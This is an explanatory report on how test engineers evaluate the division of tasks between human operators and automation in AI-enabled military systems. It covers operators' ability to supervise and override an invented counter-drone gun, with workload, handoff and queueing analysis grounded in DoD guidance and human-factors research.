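# Dividing tasks between operators and automation in AI-enabled military systems: allocation, handoffs and intervention

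## What is divided, between whom, and what the tester must confirm

A military system that uses artificial intelligence (AI) divides the work of a mission between human operators and software. Engineers call this division function allocation. For example, a program may pick out targets on a radar screen while a soldier decides which to fire at, or the program may do both while the soldier watches. This allocation largely determines how busy the operators will be and whether they can stop the system when it goes wrong.

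Testers must find out whether a division of tasks between operators and automation works before soldiers depend on it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which issues guidance on testing AI across the US armed forces, addressed this in an April 2024 framework on human-systems integration, the discipline of fitting equipment to the people who will use it. CDAO (2024) announced the framework that May, together with others on testing AI models, integrating them into larger systems and operational testing. On the page about function allocation, the CDAO asks testers to confirm that people and automation can complete all the tasks assigned to them and can trade tasks with each other. It also warns that a person assigned to supervise and override the automation cannot do so if it makes decisions too fast for anyone to monitor.

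An operator who can manage each task individually may still fail when several fall due in the same minute. Testers therefore measure workload, the physical, mental and time demands of a person's tasks relative to what that person has available. Machines can also run out of capacity, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for an allocation that overtaxes neither operators nor machines. Operators and machines must also be able to trade tasks. A handoff is the planned transfer of a task from machine to operator, from operator to machine, or from one operator to another. It can fail even when both parties do the task well, because the one receiving it may not know how far the other had got.

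### A base, its drones and one operator

This example, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate these terms. A military base defends itself against small attack drones with a radar, cameras, a gun and software that connects them. One operator supervises the whole system from a console. The system keeps a running record, called a track, of each object in the air. At peak, six tracks arrive a minute. The operator needs 8 seconds to check a track against the camera picture and the list of friendly flights. When the software selects a track to shoot at, it announces the engagement on the screen and fires 6 seconds later unless the operator stops it.

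The work has six parts, which follow the CDAO's own table of functions. The details are again invented.

| Task | What it means at the base | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Decide whether a track is a hostile drone, a friendly one or a bird | Software |
| Prioritise | Rank hostile tracks by how soon they could do damage | Software |
| Engage | Aim and fire | Software |
| Terminate the engagement | Cease fire | Software once the target falls; operator at any time |
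| Monitor | Check tracks, equipment and the software's choices | Operator |
| Communicate | Keep the commander and neighbouring units informed | Operator |

A designer who thinks only of shooting down drones would end the table at the fourth row. An allocation also creates monitoring, coordination and communication tasks that it does not list, known as invisible work. The last two rows cover only some of this work. For example, if a neighbouring unit calls to ask whether the drone over the fence is one of theirs, the operator has to answer, but the table includes no time for the call.

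### Holding a task and being able to do it

Here, a task is a piece of work with an outcome that a tester can check. Authority means being assigned to perform the task, responsibility means being held to account for its outcome, and capability means being able to complete it. At the base, the software has the authority to engage, while the operator and the commander are responsible for what it hits. If the gun has a manual mode that the operator has trained on, the operator also has the capability to engage, but not the authority. The software can also have authority without capability. If it was trained to recognise small quadcopters, it still has the authority to identify every track when a winged drone that it was not trained on appears.

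Pentagon documents make this harder to follow than it need be, because they use the word "autonomy" in two senses. When the CDAO discusses allocation, it uses "autonomy" to mean what this report calls capability. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems adopts an older definition, in which autonomy is the delegation of a task to a machine and AI is one means of carrying out the task. That is much closer to authority. A test plan that grants the software "autonomy over engagement" might therefore mean that the software is able to engage or that it is allowed to, and an engineer would test those two claims quite differently.

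The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that when a system takes physical action without human control, safety responsibilities and risks move from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. But the department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems says that accountability for employing a system is not a test function. The two positions can be reconciled if the tester is accountable for describing the system's limits correctly and the commander for using it within them, though an inquiry after an accident might not separate their responsibilities so clearly.

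The technology does not dictate any of these assignments. Singh (2025) illustrates this with cars. When a driver drifts across a line, a lane-departure system only warns the driver, while a lane-keeping system steers. Emergency braking takes control of the vehicle, whereas with adaptive cruise control the driver hands over part of the task. Carmakers can divide the work quite differently for the same hazard, and Singh treats that division as an architectural decision.

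### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control describe a person's role when the machine is about to act. With a person in the loop, the machine cannot act until that person approves. With a person on the loop, the machine acts by itself while the person supervises and can override it. With a person out of the loop, the machine acts without human approval or supervision. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, uses the same three categories for weapons that select targets and apply force. Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe an operator who has lost track of what the automation is doing, though that operator may still be at the console with full authority to intervene.

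The base's operator is on the loop for engagements. The Pentagon calls such a weapon "operator-supervised". Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input, but its design lets an operator override it. The definition doesn't specify how much time the operator gets to do so, which matters to the tester. The discussion of approval and override covers what law and policy require of such designs.

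These labels suit single tasks better than whole systems. According to The Cipher Brief, most current weapons have an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy only for tasks such as steering in the final approach, navigating through jamming or avoiding collisions. A person can therefore approve a strike but play no part in the last seconds of flight. The label "human in the loop" would be true of the whole weapon, but a tester would learn little from it about those seconds.

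The loop is a decision cycle that military readers know as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model from the American strategist John Boyd. At the base, the radar detects an object, and the software classifies it, selects it for engagement and fires. With an older gun, the crew performed most of those steps. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense names the lack of continuous operator control as a key difficulty for testing, since the machine must run the cycle itself in whatever conditions it meets.

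The CDAO sorts thirteen topics in human-systems integration by the phases of this cycle and puts function allocation under "act", with usability and training. This placement is a little odd, because observing and interpreting have to be assigned too. The Department of Defense, in its summary of the scheme, expects AI-enabled systems to perform every step and people to interact with them throughout, so it is better to treat allocation as part of every phase.

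A supervisor also has a decision cycle, but it starts late because the first thing to observe is usually something the machine has already done. An intervention is any act by the operator that changes, stops or takes over what the machine is doing. An intervention point is a moment in a task when an intervention can still change the outcome. The intervention window runs from the first sign that the machine is about to make a mistake to the last moment when someone can stop it. If the first sign at the base is the announcement of an engagement, the window is 6 seconds. If the screen has already shown a friendly drone labelled as hostile for half a minute, the window is much longer, but only for an operator who was looking at the screen.

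### The tester, and the time for changing a design

The test engineer usually works for the government, on a team independent of the company that builds the system. The company also tests its own product. The government's developmental testing takes place during design and development, to find faults and inform the design. Operational testing puts the system under realistic mission conditions with representative users, meaning ordinary soldiers rather than engineers who know the system well. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes developmental testing as focused on safety of flight and on whether the product meets its specifications and contract, and operational testing as focused on tactics and operating concepts. The allocation of tasks concerns both kinds of testing, because it is part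 of the design but its faults tend to appear only when real operators face a real workload.

Test engineers report to the program manager, who runs the acquisition and can order design changes, and the effect of their report depends heavily on when it arrives. The earliest opportunity to influence the design comes before the program has compared alternative systems. The Department of Defense observes in the AI guidebook that human-factors specialists can already evaluate the concept of employment, the description of how a unit would use the system, at that stage, often before anyone has sketched the machine-learning component. For the base, this might take a mock-up of the console, a few operators and a stopwatch. Before any engagement software was written, the team would learn that a check takes 8 seconds, and moving a task between the operators and the automation would then require only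 a revised document.

In a major program, engineers later design the hardware and software in detail during a phase called engineering and manufacturing development. Developmental testers report their findings to the program manager throughout. The phase cannot end until the design is stable, and low-rate production follows. Full operational test results are reviewed at the next major decision, which is whether to produce at full rate. An engineer who discovers only then that the operator cannot keep up has to ask for changes to a design that others regard as finished. The department warns in the same guidebook that redesign will be necessary if people cannot work with a model in the way the mission needs, even if the model performs as desired. Programs on faster acquisition routes follow other calendars, and the CDAO wants realistic mission conditions in testing from early development onwards,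 partly so that such problems are found sooner.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to evaluate the tasks of the human and the machine together: what the combination is meant to do, how it is meant to do it and what might prevent it. They must also evaluate usability, response time, how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly and how often it does something unintended. The list includes workload, but the manual uses the term to mean how much work the system can handle. A test team could therefore meet the workload requirement by reporting tracks processed per minute, without measuring the operator's workload.

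The manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns a strategy by trial and reward, because the department considers test procedures for it immature. The department's AI guidebook lists automated defensive weapons among the uses of reinforcement learning. If the invented base's software had learnt when to fire in this way, its operational testers would need to find test procedures elsewhere.

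### One split, two missions

A tester who confirms an allocation confirms it only for a particular mission, because the same division of tasks, with the same authority to stop the gun, can work on a quiet night and fail at peak. Suppose that on a quiet night one track reaches the base every ten minutes. The operator has checked it well before the software announces anything, and can recognize an identification error. At peak, the software may announce a track the operator has not yet started checking. If the operator starts then, the check ends 2 seconds after the gun fires.

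Putting the operator in the loop would fix this fault but might create a worse one. The Cipher Brief compares two Ukrainian systems. One of them, Octopus, is an interceptor drone that destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that in a saturation attack, where defenders face more drones than they can consider one by one, waiting for approvals can lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than supervised automatic fire. It gives no casualty figures for the comparison, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because an approval can't protect anyone if it comes after the drone has struck.

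Avengers, an AI platform that searches drone and camera feeds for targets, leaves the decision to people, who validate what it finds and allocate scarce munitions. The platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, more than one a minute around the clock. The article raises the question of when tired analysts begin to approve recommendations they can no longer evaluate. That depends on how many analysts share the work and how long each validation takes. A tester would need both numbers, which the article does not give.

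## How tasks are assigned to people and machines

At the invented base, the software identifies, ranks and shoots at drones while the operator monitors and communicates. A designer could have reached that division by several methods. Each overlooks different things, so knowing which one the designer used helps a tester judge where to look for faults. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, sets out two questions to answer before using any of these methods: must the whole system be automatic, for example for safety reasons, and can it be? If the answer to either is no, someone has to divide the work. The base's system can't be fully automatic because its software can't take a phone call from a neighbouring unit.

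### Comparing people with machines

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that included eleven statements about what people and the machines of the time each did better. Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". According to *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011), a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used way to allocate functions.

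| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying great force precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Routine, repetitive tasks |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what matters | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
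| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

A designer who applied the list literally would compare people and machines on each function and automate whatever the machine does better. At the base, the machine would aim and fire, because those tasks need speed and precise force. The operator would handle identification, because in 1951 people were better at perceiving patterns and exercising judgement. The base does the opposite, which would not have shocked Fitts and his co-authors, who wrote that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. De Winter and Dodou accept that some of the list's eleven statements may no longer hold.

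Even with updated statements, the list would leave out fatigue, training, cost, the links between tasks, and tasks that neither people nor machines do well. For example, if a friendly unit and the enemy fly the same model of quadcopter, neither the operator nor the software can tell the drones apart by looking. Someone following the list would still assign the task to whichever was slightly better at looking, but the base needs a radio beacon on the friendly drones or a phone call from their pilots.

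Jordan raised a deeper objection in 1963. He accepted the facts in every version of the list but rejected the comparison itself. He argued that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible, so the two complement each other. Once an engineer describes a person's work in terms that also fit a machine, the engineer can build a machine to do it, and the method ends up removing the person from the system. At the base, the software examines every track in the same way at any hour, and the operator knows that a neighbouring unit is surveying a road this afternoon. Correct identification needs both, so it makes little sense to ask which of them is better at it.

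Fitts later partly agreed with his critics. In 1962 he wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list, and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". The psychologist James Reason later described the difficulty as a paradox, in which a machine should do any task that someone can describe exactly and only a person can do the rest. Machine learning has weakened the second half of that rule, because engineers can train software to recognise drones from labelled pictures even though nobody has written down how people recognise them.

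De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list as a scientific theory. They argue that it explains how designers have already allocated tasks, in aircraft and cars for instance, and was never a procedure for making new allocations. That is a reasonable defence of the list's place in history, but it doesn't give test engineers a method. The list can still prompt them to ask for evidence. If a contractor claims that the software identifies drones better than people do, a tester can ask how both performed on the same tracks. Such data have long been scarce. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex plants, point out that Fitts and his colleagues had already seen the need for a research programme to produce them.

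### Levels and stages of automation

Fitts's method assigns each function entirely to either a person or a machine. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described a scale of steps between full human control and full automation. The scale usually has ten levels.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
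| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

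The scale assigns each function a number, which is easy to write into a specification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) included a table of levels in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human-factors design standard. The base's gun engages targets at level 6 because the software announces a target and fires unless the operator objects. If the operator had to approve each shot, it would be at level 5. But like the label "operator-supervised", the number doesn't specify how long the operator has to object. Level 6 covers veto periods of both six seconds and six minutes.

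A single number also can't show how automation varies within a system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore assigns a separate level to each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The base is highly automated in the first two stages, since the radar finds objects and the software labels them. The third stage is at level 6, and the fourth is also highly automated. A second base might also fire after a veto period but show its operator unlabelled tracks. The two guns would share a single overall level, but the second operator would have to identify each object before deciding whether to veto the shot.

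To choose among such profiles, Parasuraman and colleagues first ask whether each would raise the operator's mental workload, reduce their awareness of what is going on, lead them to rely on the automation without enough checking, or erode their skills through disuse. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do. A designer might keep the base's labels and lower the level of automation only at the third stage, so that the software suggests targets near friendly flight routes and waits for approval before firing.

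The weakness of these levels is that they describe only the machine. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, note that a system with a low level of automation may in practice control a person who is too busy, or has too little information, to question its suggestions. Operators may also constantly override a system with a high level. In both cases, the balance of control is the reverse of what the level implies. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they report a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and observations of real systems. A tester can use the levels to describe a design but would be unwise to use them to predict an operator's performance.

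### The remainder, and how automation changes it

Designers who think mainly about what the machine can do often end up with what engineers call leftover allocation. They automate as many functions as the technology permits and assume that the operator will do the rest. This approach doesn't require them to compare human and machine abilities or set a level of automation.

Suppose the base's contractor already had a good image classifier and a good gun controller. It would automate identification and firing, and leave the operator to clear jams, count ammunition, answer the phone and judge the tracks that the classifier could not label. Each job is manageable, but they have little in common. Counting ammunition doesn't help the operator understand what is in the sky, which they need to do as soon as an unlabelled track appears. Feigh and Pritchett argue that operators with such an incoherent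 set of tasks can neither coordinate their search for information nor adapt sensibly when conditions change. A better role might combine keeping the list of friendly flights, talking to neighbouring units and deciding whether an unclear track is friendly. All three depend on the same knowledge, so doing one prepares the operator for the others.

The tasks left to the operator also tend to include watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Designers find it easiest to automate standard work in clearly defined conditions, so operators get the least support in unusual conditions, when they need it most. Fitts's report had urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over after a breakdown. It suggested having machines monitor people instead.

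Leftover allocation assumes that automating some of an operator's tasks leaves the others unchanged. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) reject that assumption, along with any method that substitutes machines for people function by function. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Critics of such methods use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a function without changing the rest of the work. With the base's older gun, a crew member followed a drone by eye and had a fair idea of what it was before anyone fired. With the new software, the operator still has a role in identification but must judge whether a label is right after seeing less of the drone's flight, which is a different skill. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how to make people and automation "get along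 together" instead of asking who does what.

De Winter and Dodou collect practical replies from defenders of allocation. Lintern argues that researchers who give up on allocation cannot expect engineers to take them seriously. Sheridan says that nobody has yet worked out what human-machine cooperation means in useful terms. De Winter and Dodou add that theories of complementarity do not tell a designer whether to automate a given function and are hard to prove wrong. These arguments have some force, because a contractor can't price "getting along" between people and machines, and somebody still has to decide whether the software or the operator controls the trigger.

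The two camps are closer than their language suggests. Two years before Dekker and Woods, Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it, which is why they made its effects on people their main test of a design. The two camps disagree about whether a designer can predict those changes from the type and level of automation. The gap between prediction and observation favours Dekker and Woods on that point, but someone still has to assign the tasks.

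Some criticism of Fitts's tradition goes too far. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human engineering tried from the start to make people perform as reliably as machines, through training, design and automation. But the foreword to Fitts's own report contains a warning against relying only on a machine model of human behaviour.

### Five requirements for any allocation

Feigh and Pritchett used earlier research to derive five requirements that any allocation should meet, however the designer arrived at it. They did not claim that one allocation could be best for every operation. Their requirements suit testers, who usually receive an allocation that someone else has chosen.

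The first requirement is that each person or machine can perform every function assigned to it, with each function considered separately. Fitts's comparison addresses only this requirement. Feigh and Pritchett observe that designers often hold machines to a lower standard than people, asking whether a machine can perform a function in expected conditions but not whether it could be held accountable for the result. The base's software fails this requirement when an unfamiliar winged drone appears.

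Each person or machine must also be able to perform all its functions together under realistic conditions. These first two requirements cover the CDAO's demand about completing assigned tasks.

Third, the allocation must require only a reasonable amount of teamwork. Dividing a job adds coordination work that is easy to overlook. If a neighbouring unit reports that it is about to launch a drone, the base's operator has to enter the flight so that the software doesn't label it hostile. This step was unnecessary under an older arrangement, in which the same person took the call and aimed the gun. Automation can also interrupt at bad moments, because most software doesn't detect when someone is busy, as a human colleague usually would. Feigh and Pritchett recommend that designers count this teamwork and then apply the first two requirements again with it included.

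The fourth requirement concerns how the work unfolds in time. Feigh and Pritchett give the example of an aircraft whose pilot controls pitch while an autothrottle controls speed. A change in speed alters the pitch, so the pilot has to keep correcting for the autothrottle, even though the two functions look separate. The base could have a similar fault if the software re-sorts its list of threats every second, because an operator who is checking the third track may look back and find a different one in its place. A tester would not discover this from a table of tasks, and they expect many such problems to appear only in a detailed simulation or in actual operations. An allocation that dictates the operator's every step can also do harm, because people then invent workarounds or stop using the automation.

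The last requirement is that designers choose the allocation deliberately, before they build the technology and its displays. Once a program has paid for the software, managers may prefer new procedures and more training to a redesign. For a tester, a long manual on how operators should compensate for the software may therefore be a sign of an allocation fault that was discovered late.

The requirements don't determine which tasks go to people and which to machines, and they don't set thresholds for passing. For example, Feigh and Pritchett don't say how much teamwork is "reasonable". The program has to set that threshold for its own mission. Otherwise, a tester can describe the teamwork but has no basis for failing it.

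### Mapping who depends on whom

Sheridan had complained that nobody could define cooperation in terms an engineer could use. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers such terms in the most concrete method described here. It starts from interdependence, the relationships that people and machines rely on to do a job together. Some are "hard", meaning that the job fails without them. For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with a heavier load. Others are "soft", meaning that they help but aren't strictly necessary, like a warning to watch one's step that makes the work safer. Johnson and colleagues suspect that soft relationships often distinguish great teams from good ones. Allocation methods tend to miss them, because a designer who has found a person or machine able to do a task has no reason to look for how others could help.

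The analyst first breaks the job into small tasks and writes down what each one requires, including knowledge, perception and skill. The analyst next lists the possible arrangements, in which one party performs the task and the others support it, and then gives each party a colour.

| Colour | The performer | The supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make it more efficient |
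| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it, but not enough | Has to help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Any colour other than green in the performer's column marks a point where the machine or person may fail, and any colour other than red in the supporter's column marks a point where help is possible. For each relationship worth supporting, the designer specifies what one party must be able to see of the other's work (observability), what it must be able to expect the other to do (predictability) and how it can influence the other's actions (directability).

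At the base, the software would be rated yellow for identifying drones, and the operator would be rated yellow for supporting it. To help, the operator has to see the label beside the camera picture and know that a label will always appear before the software announces an engagement. The operator also needs a way to correct the label, and an analyst could find on paper, in an afternoon, that the design described so far lacks one. It only lets the operator stop the gun, so if the label stays wrong, the software may select the same friendly drone again a few seconds later.

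Each remedy can create new dependencies. For example, if the designer adds a button for correcting labels, the operator needs to see that the software has accepted the correction. Johnson and colleagues therefore have designers check every change against the whole system.

Johnson's team used the method in a 2013 virtual robotics competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Twenty-six teams operated a simulated humanoid robot remotely, with a delay of at least half a second. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. Johnson's team first automated the grasp and lift by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This failed repeatedly. The robot could not check its own grip, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then let the operator step through the recording with a preview of each movement, but any failure still meant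 starting again. The approach worked only when the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

Over five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 such scripts. Half needed no intervention, and eight failed, but the operator recovered from all eight failures. The runs also suggest caution about removing rarely used controls. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands through a convenient virtual arm and the rest by moving individual joints, but without joint control the team would have failed three of the five runs.

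The team won the competition with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. This is good evidence that people can build a demanding system this way, but weaker evidence that the method caused the win, since the teams also differed in walking software and operator skill. The operator paused the script an average of nine times a run, and the hose stayed in place during the pauses. An attack drone won't stay in place during a pause, so a military designer can use the same analysis, but fewer of the remedies will probably fit.

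### When an update changes what the software can do

Johnson and colleagues warn that the colours describe the design at one point in development and must change as the design does. Learning-based software may keep changing after the unit has started using the system. New training data can improve performance on one kind of target and worsen it on another.

A software update can change the operator's part in identification even if nobody reassigns a task. In an invented example, the old version of the base's software often labelled winged drones as birds, so the operator learnt to check tracks labelled "bird" and to trust those labelled "hostile". The new version is more accurate overall and recognises winged drones, but it sometimes labels a large bird "hostile". Out of habit, the operator still checks the "bird" tracks, when the "hostile" ones now need checking.

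In a simulation described in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025), changing only how a person and an AI shared the work significantly changed the results. A drone scanned roads for mines, a person or an AI classified each road as clear or not, and an unmanned vehicle followed the chosen route. The AI was faster, but its performance varied more with terrain. The simulation compared several arrangements, including one in which the AI and the person divided the terrain according to past performance and another in which the person had to approve the AI's classifications. Enlarging the map while keeping the density of mines the same also greatly changed how some arrangements performed relative to others. Mixed teams did not reliably fall between the all-human and all-AI results, so a tester can't estimate a team's performance by testing the person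 and the AI separately and assuming the team will fall in between.

The simulated people followed simple rules. In the approval arrangement, for instance, the person required less confidence from the AI after each correct classification and 20 per cent more after the vehicle hit a mine. Real operators are less consistent, so the figures would not apply to a real minefield. However, the simulation suggests that if a designer divides terrain according to the AI's past performance, an update to the AI can leave it with ground that the person now classifies better.

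In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense says developers build AI-enabled systems in repeated cycles, closely tied to the concept of employment. It therefore wants developmental testers to send their measurements to the people who write that concept as well as to the software developers. At the base, the people who decide which tracks the operator should check would then learn about the birds.

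Others would keep more than one allocation available. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) draws on a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocation means exploring the trade-offs between alternatives. The paper itself proposes building trust into allocations that change while people and machines are working. A simpler lesson for updates is to keep a record of the alternatives the designer rejected and why, because those reasons may not apply to the new version. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), a review of allocation for highly automated nuclear reactors, concludes that operators need new information when machines do more to run the plant. An operator at the base would similarly need to know which errors the new version makes, not only that its accuracy has improved.

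A cautious test team would tie each confirmed allocation to a software version. After an update, it would retest every task the new version affects. It would also retest monitoring, even if accuracy had improved, because the operator's checks depend on where errors occur as well as how many there are.

### Who acts and who answers for it

The table below splits the base's six tasks by authority, responsibility and capability. All its details are invented, and it assumes that the gun has a manual mode.

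| Task | Authority: who performs it | Responsibility: who answers for it | Capability: who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Software | Operator | Software, for small quadcopters; operator, at 8 seconds a track |
| Prioritise | Software | Operator | Software; operator, when tracks are few |
| Engage | Software | Operator and commander | Software; operator, in manual mode |
| Terminate the engagement | Software once the target falls; operator at any time | Operator | Both, though the operator has 6 seconds to prevent the first shot |
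| Monitor | Operator | Operator | Operator, when tracks are few |
| Communicate | Operator | Operator and commander | Operator |

In the first three rows, the software acts and people answer for the result. The researcher David Woods called this a double bind in 1985. Feigh and Pritchett explain that it is so common because people remain responsible for what automation does unless someone has proved it safe in all foreseeable conditions. An operator who can't tell whether the software is right has to trust it anyway, and may trust it too much or too little. After an accident, investigators may call the misplaced trust human error, even though the allocation left the operator with no good basis for trusting the software or doubting it.

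Suppose the gun shoots down a friendly survey drone. The software identified it, ranked it and fired. Investigators will ask the operator why nobody stopped the engagement. To answer well, the operator would have had to compare the label with the camera picture, consider whether the ranking made sense and confirm that the gun was aiming at the announced target. Because the operator is held responsible, each of the three automated tasks creates a monitoring task. The designer listed all three, along with watching the equipment, as "monitor" and did not consider how long they would take.

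The table omits some less visible work. The operator also enters friendly flights, notices when fog makes the camera unreliable, and remembers which track they were examining when the phone rang. Adding staff may not remove this work, because two operators have to tell each other which tracks they have checked.

A designer can narrow the mismatch by giving the operator more authority, for example by requiring their approval before the gun fires near a friendly flight route, or by reducing what the operator answers for. The second option needs a decision by the commander and perhaps a lawyer, and would be hard to defend if nobody else accepted the responsibility. If the mismatch remains, the tester can at least specify the monitoring in the test plan. For each row in which the software acts and a person answers for the result, the plan should name what the person must check, the information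 they need to check it, the control that would correct an error, and the time the whole action takes.

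## Checking that the operator can complete every assigned task

Once a test plan lists what the operator must check and how long each action takes, the tester can add up the times. At the invented base, checking a track takes 8 seconds and answering a radio call takes 9. The operator can do either task comfortably on its own. But at peak, six tracks and two calls arrive every minute, which adds up to 66 seconds of work.

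Testers can look for such overloads in four steps, each more expensive than the last. They analyse the tasks, lay the demands out on a timeline, simulate the work on a computer and finally run trials with people.

### From a task list to a timeline

In a task analysis, the analyst records what triggers each task, what information the operator needs, how long the work takes and how long it can wait. The times should come from watching operators, because a designer's estimate may cover only the visible actions. Feigh and Pritchett warn in *Requirements for effective function allocation* that when a machine takes over manual work, the person may still have to gather information, judge it and second-guess the machine. At the base, the software aims the gun, but the operator needs a few seconds to confirm that it is aiming at the right object.

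The analyst then places the tasks on a timeline. The table shows a made-up minute at the base, with a single call. The operator handles tasks in the order they arrive.

| Arrives at (seconds) | Task | Operator starts | Operator finishes | Wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Track 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | Track 2 | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| 9 | Track 3 | 16 | 24 | 7 |
| 12 | Radio call | 24 | 33 | 12 |
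| 30 | Track 4 | 33 | 41 | 3 |
| 41 | Track 5 | 41 | 49 | 0 |
| 52 | Track 6 | 52 | 60 | 0 |

The work takes 57 seconds in total, so it fits into the minute. But the caller waits 12 seconds because three tracks arrived close together. If the caller were a neighbouring unit reporting that track 3 was its own drone, the operator would finish checking the track before learning whose it was.

### Utilisation and queues

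A timeline covers one particular minute. For the peak in general, the tester can calculate utilisation, the share of the operator's time that the tasks take up. This means multiplying each task's arrival rate by its handling time and adding the results:

utilisation = (rate of task 1 × time for task 1) + (rate of task 2 × time for task 2) + …

At the base's peak, the operator receives (6 × 8) + (2 × 9) = 66 seconds of work every 60 seconds, a utilisation of 1.1. The allocation fails because the backlog grows by 6 seconds every minute. A tester who stopped the trial after two minutes might see nothing wrong, because the operator would be only 12 seconds behind. After ten minutes, each new track waits about a minute.

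If someone else answers the radio, the operator has 48 seconds of work a minute and utilisation falls to 0.8. The saving may be smaller in practice. Feigh and Pritchett note that when several mental tasks depend on the same information, adding or removing one can have a disproportionate effect. The radio calls told the operator whose drones were flying. If the operator now has to ask the colleague instead, one 6-second exchange a minute raises utilisation to 0.9.

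Even 0.8 doesn't mean that the operator checks every track promptly. If tracks arrived exactly 10 seconds apart, each 8-second check would end before the next track appeared. Real tracks come in clusters, and the operator can't save up the idle seconds before a cluster and spend them during it. For tracks that arrive at random and checks that all take the same time, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

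average wait = (utilisation × handling time) ÷ (2 × (1 − utilisation))

As utilisation approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The waits below are for 8-second checks with no calls.

| Tracks per minute | Utilisation | Average wait before the check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 4.5 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 6.75 | 0.9 | 36 |
| 7.2 | 0.96 | 96 |

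Increasing the load by a fifth, from 6 tracks a minute to 7.2, makes the average wait six times as long. At 6 tracks a minute, the operator finishes checking a track an average of 24 seconds after it appears. Whether that is soon enough to stop a wrong engagement depends on the intervention window.

These figures may make the allocation look better than it is, because drones that an attacker launches together arrive in tighter clusters than they would by chance. The formula also assumes that the operator works at a constant speed. Operators may hurry when a backlog builds up, which shortens the queue but can make their checks less careful. If an operator keeps up at a utilisation of 1.1, the tester should look at how many of the checks were correct.

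### Simulating the allocation

A computer simulation can run thousands of minutes like the one in the timeline, including rare combinations that a trial might never produce. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, 2014), from the same series as the five requirements described earlier, proposes ways to judge the results. A companion paper, *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014), provides the computational framework. The researchers demonstrate the measures on a simulated airliner flight deck during descent.

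Descent is a useful phase of flight to check because the crew's workload can jump suddenly. Feigh and Pritchett describe a case in which an air traffic controller orders a new route. The crew of a highly automated aircraft must then program it into the flight computer while answering the controller and finding new charts. Automation has lowered the crew's average workload but created a spike at a bad moment. A designer is likely to notice a workload that is always too high, but such a spike is harder to predict.

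Pritchett and colleagues' measures cover eight issues, beginning with workload and the stability of the work environment. A stable environment is regular enough for people to predict and plan for what is coming. An allocation can make it less stable when one party's action suddenly creates work for another. Suppose the base's software held back new tracks and released them in batches every 30 seconds. Utilisation would still be 0.8, but three tracks would appear at once and the third would wait 16 seconds.

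The batches would also give the operator more time between interruptions, so one measure could improve while another got worse. The researchers warn of such trade-offs and recommend examining the measures together. They designed the measures for use with models, realistic simulations that include people, and real operations. A tester can predict the operator's workload from a model and later check the prediction in a trial using the same measure.

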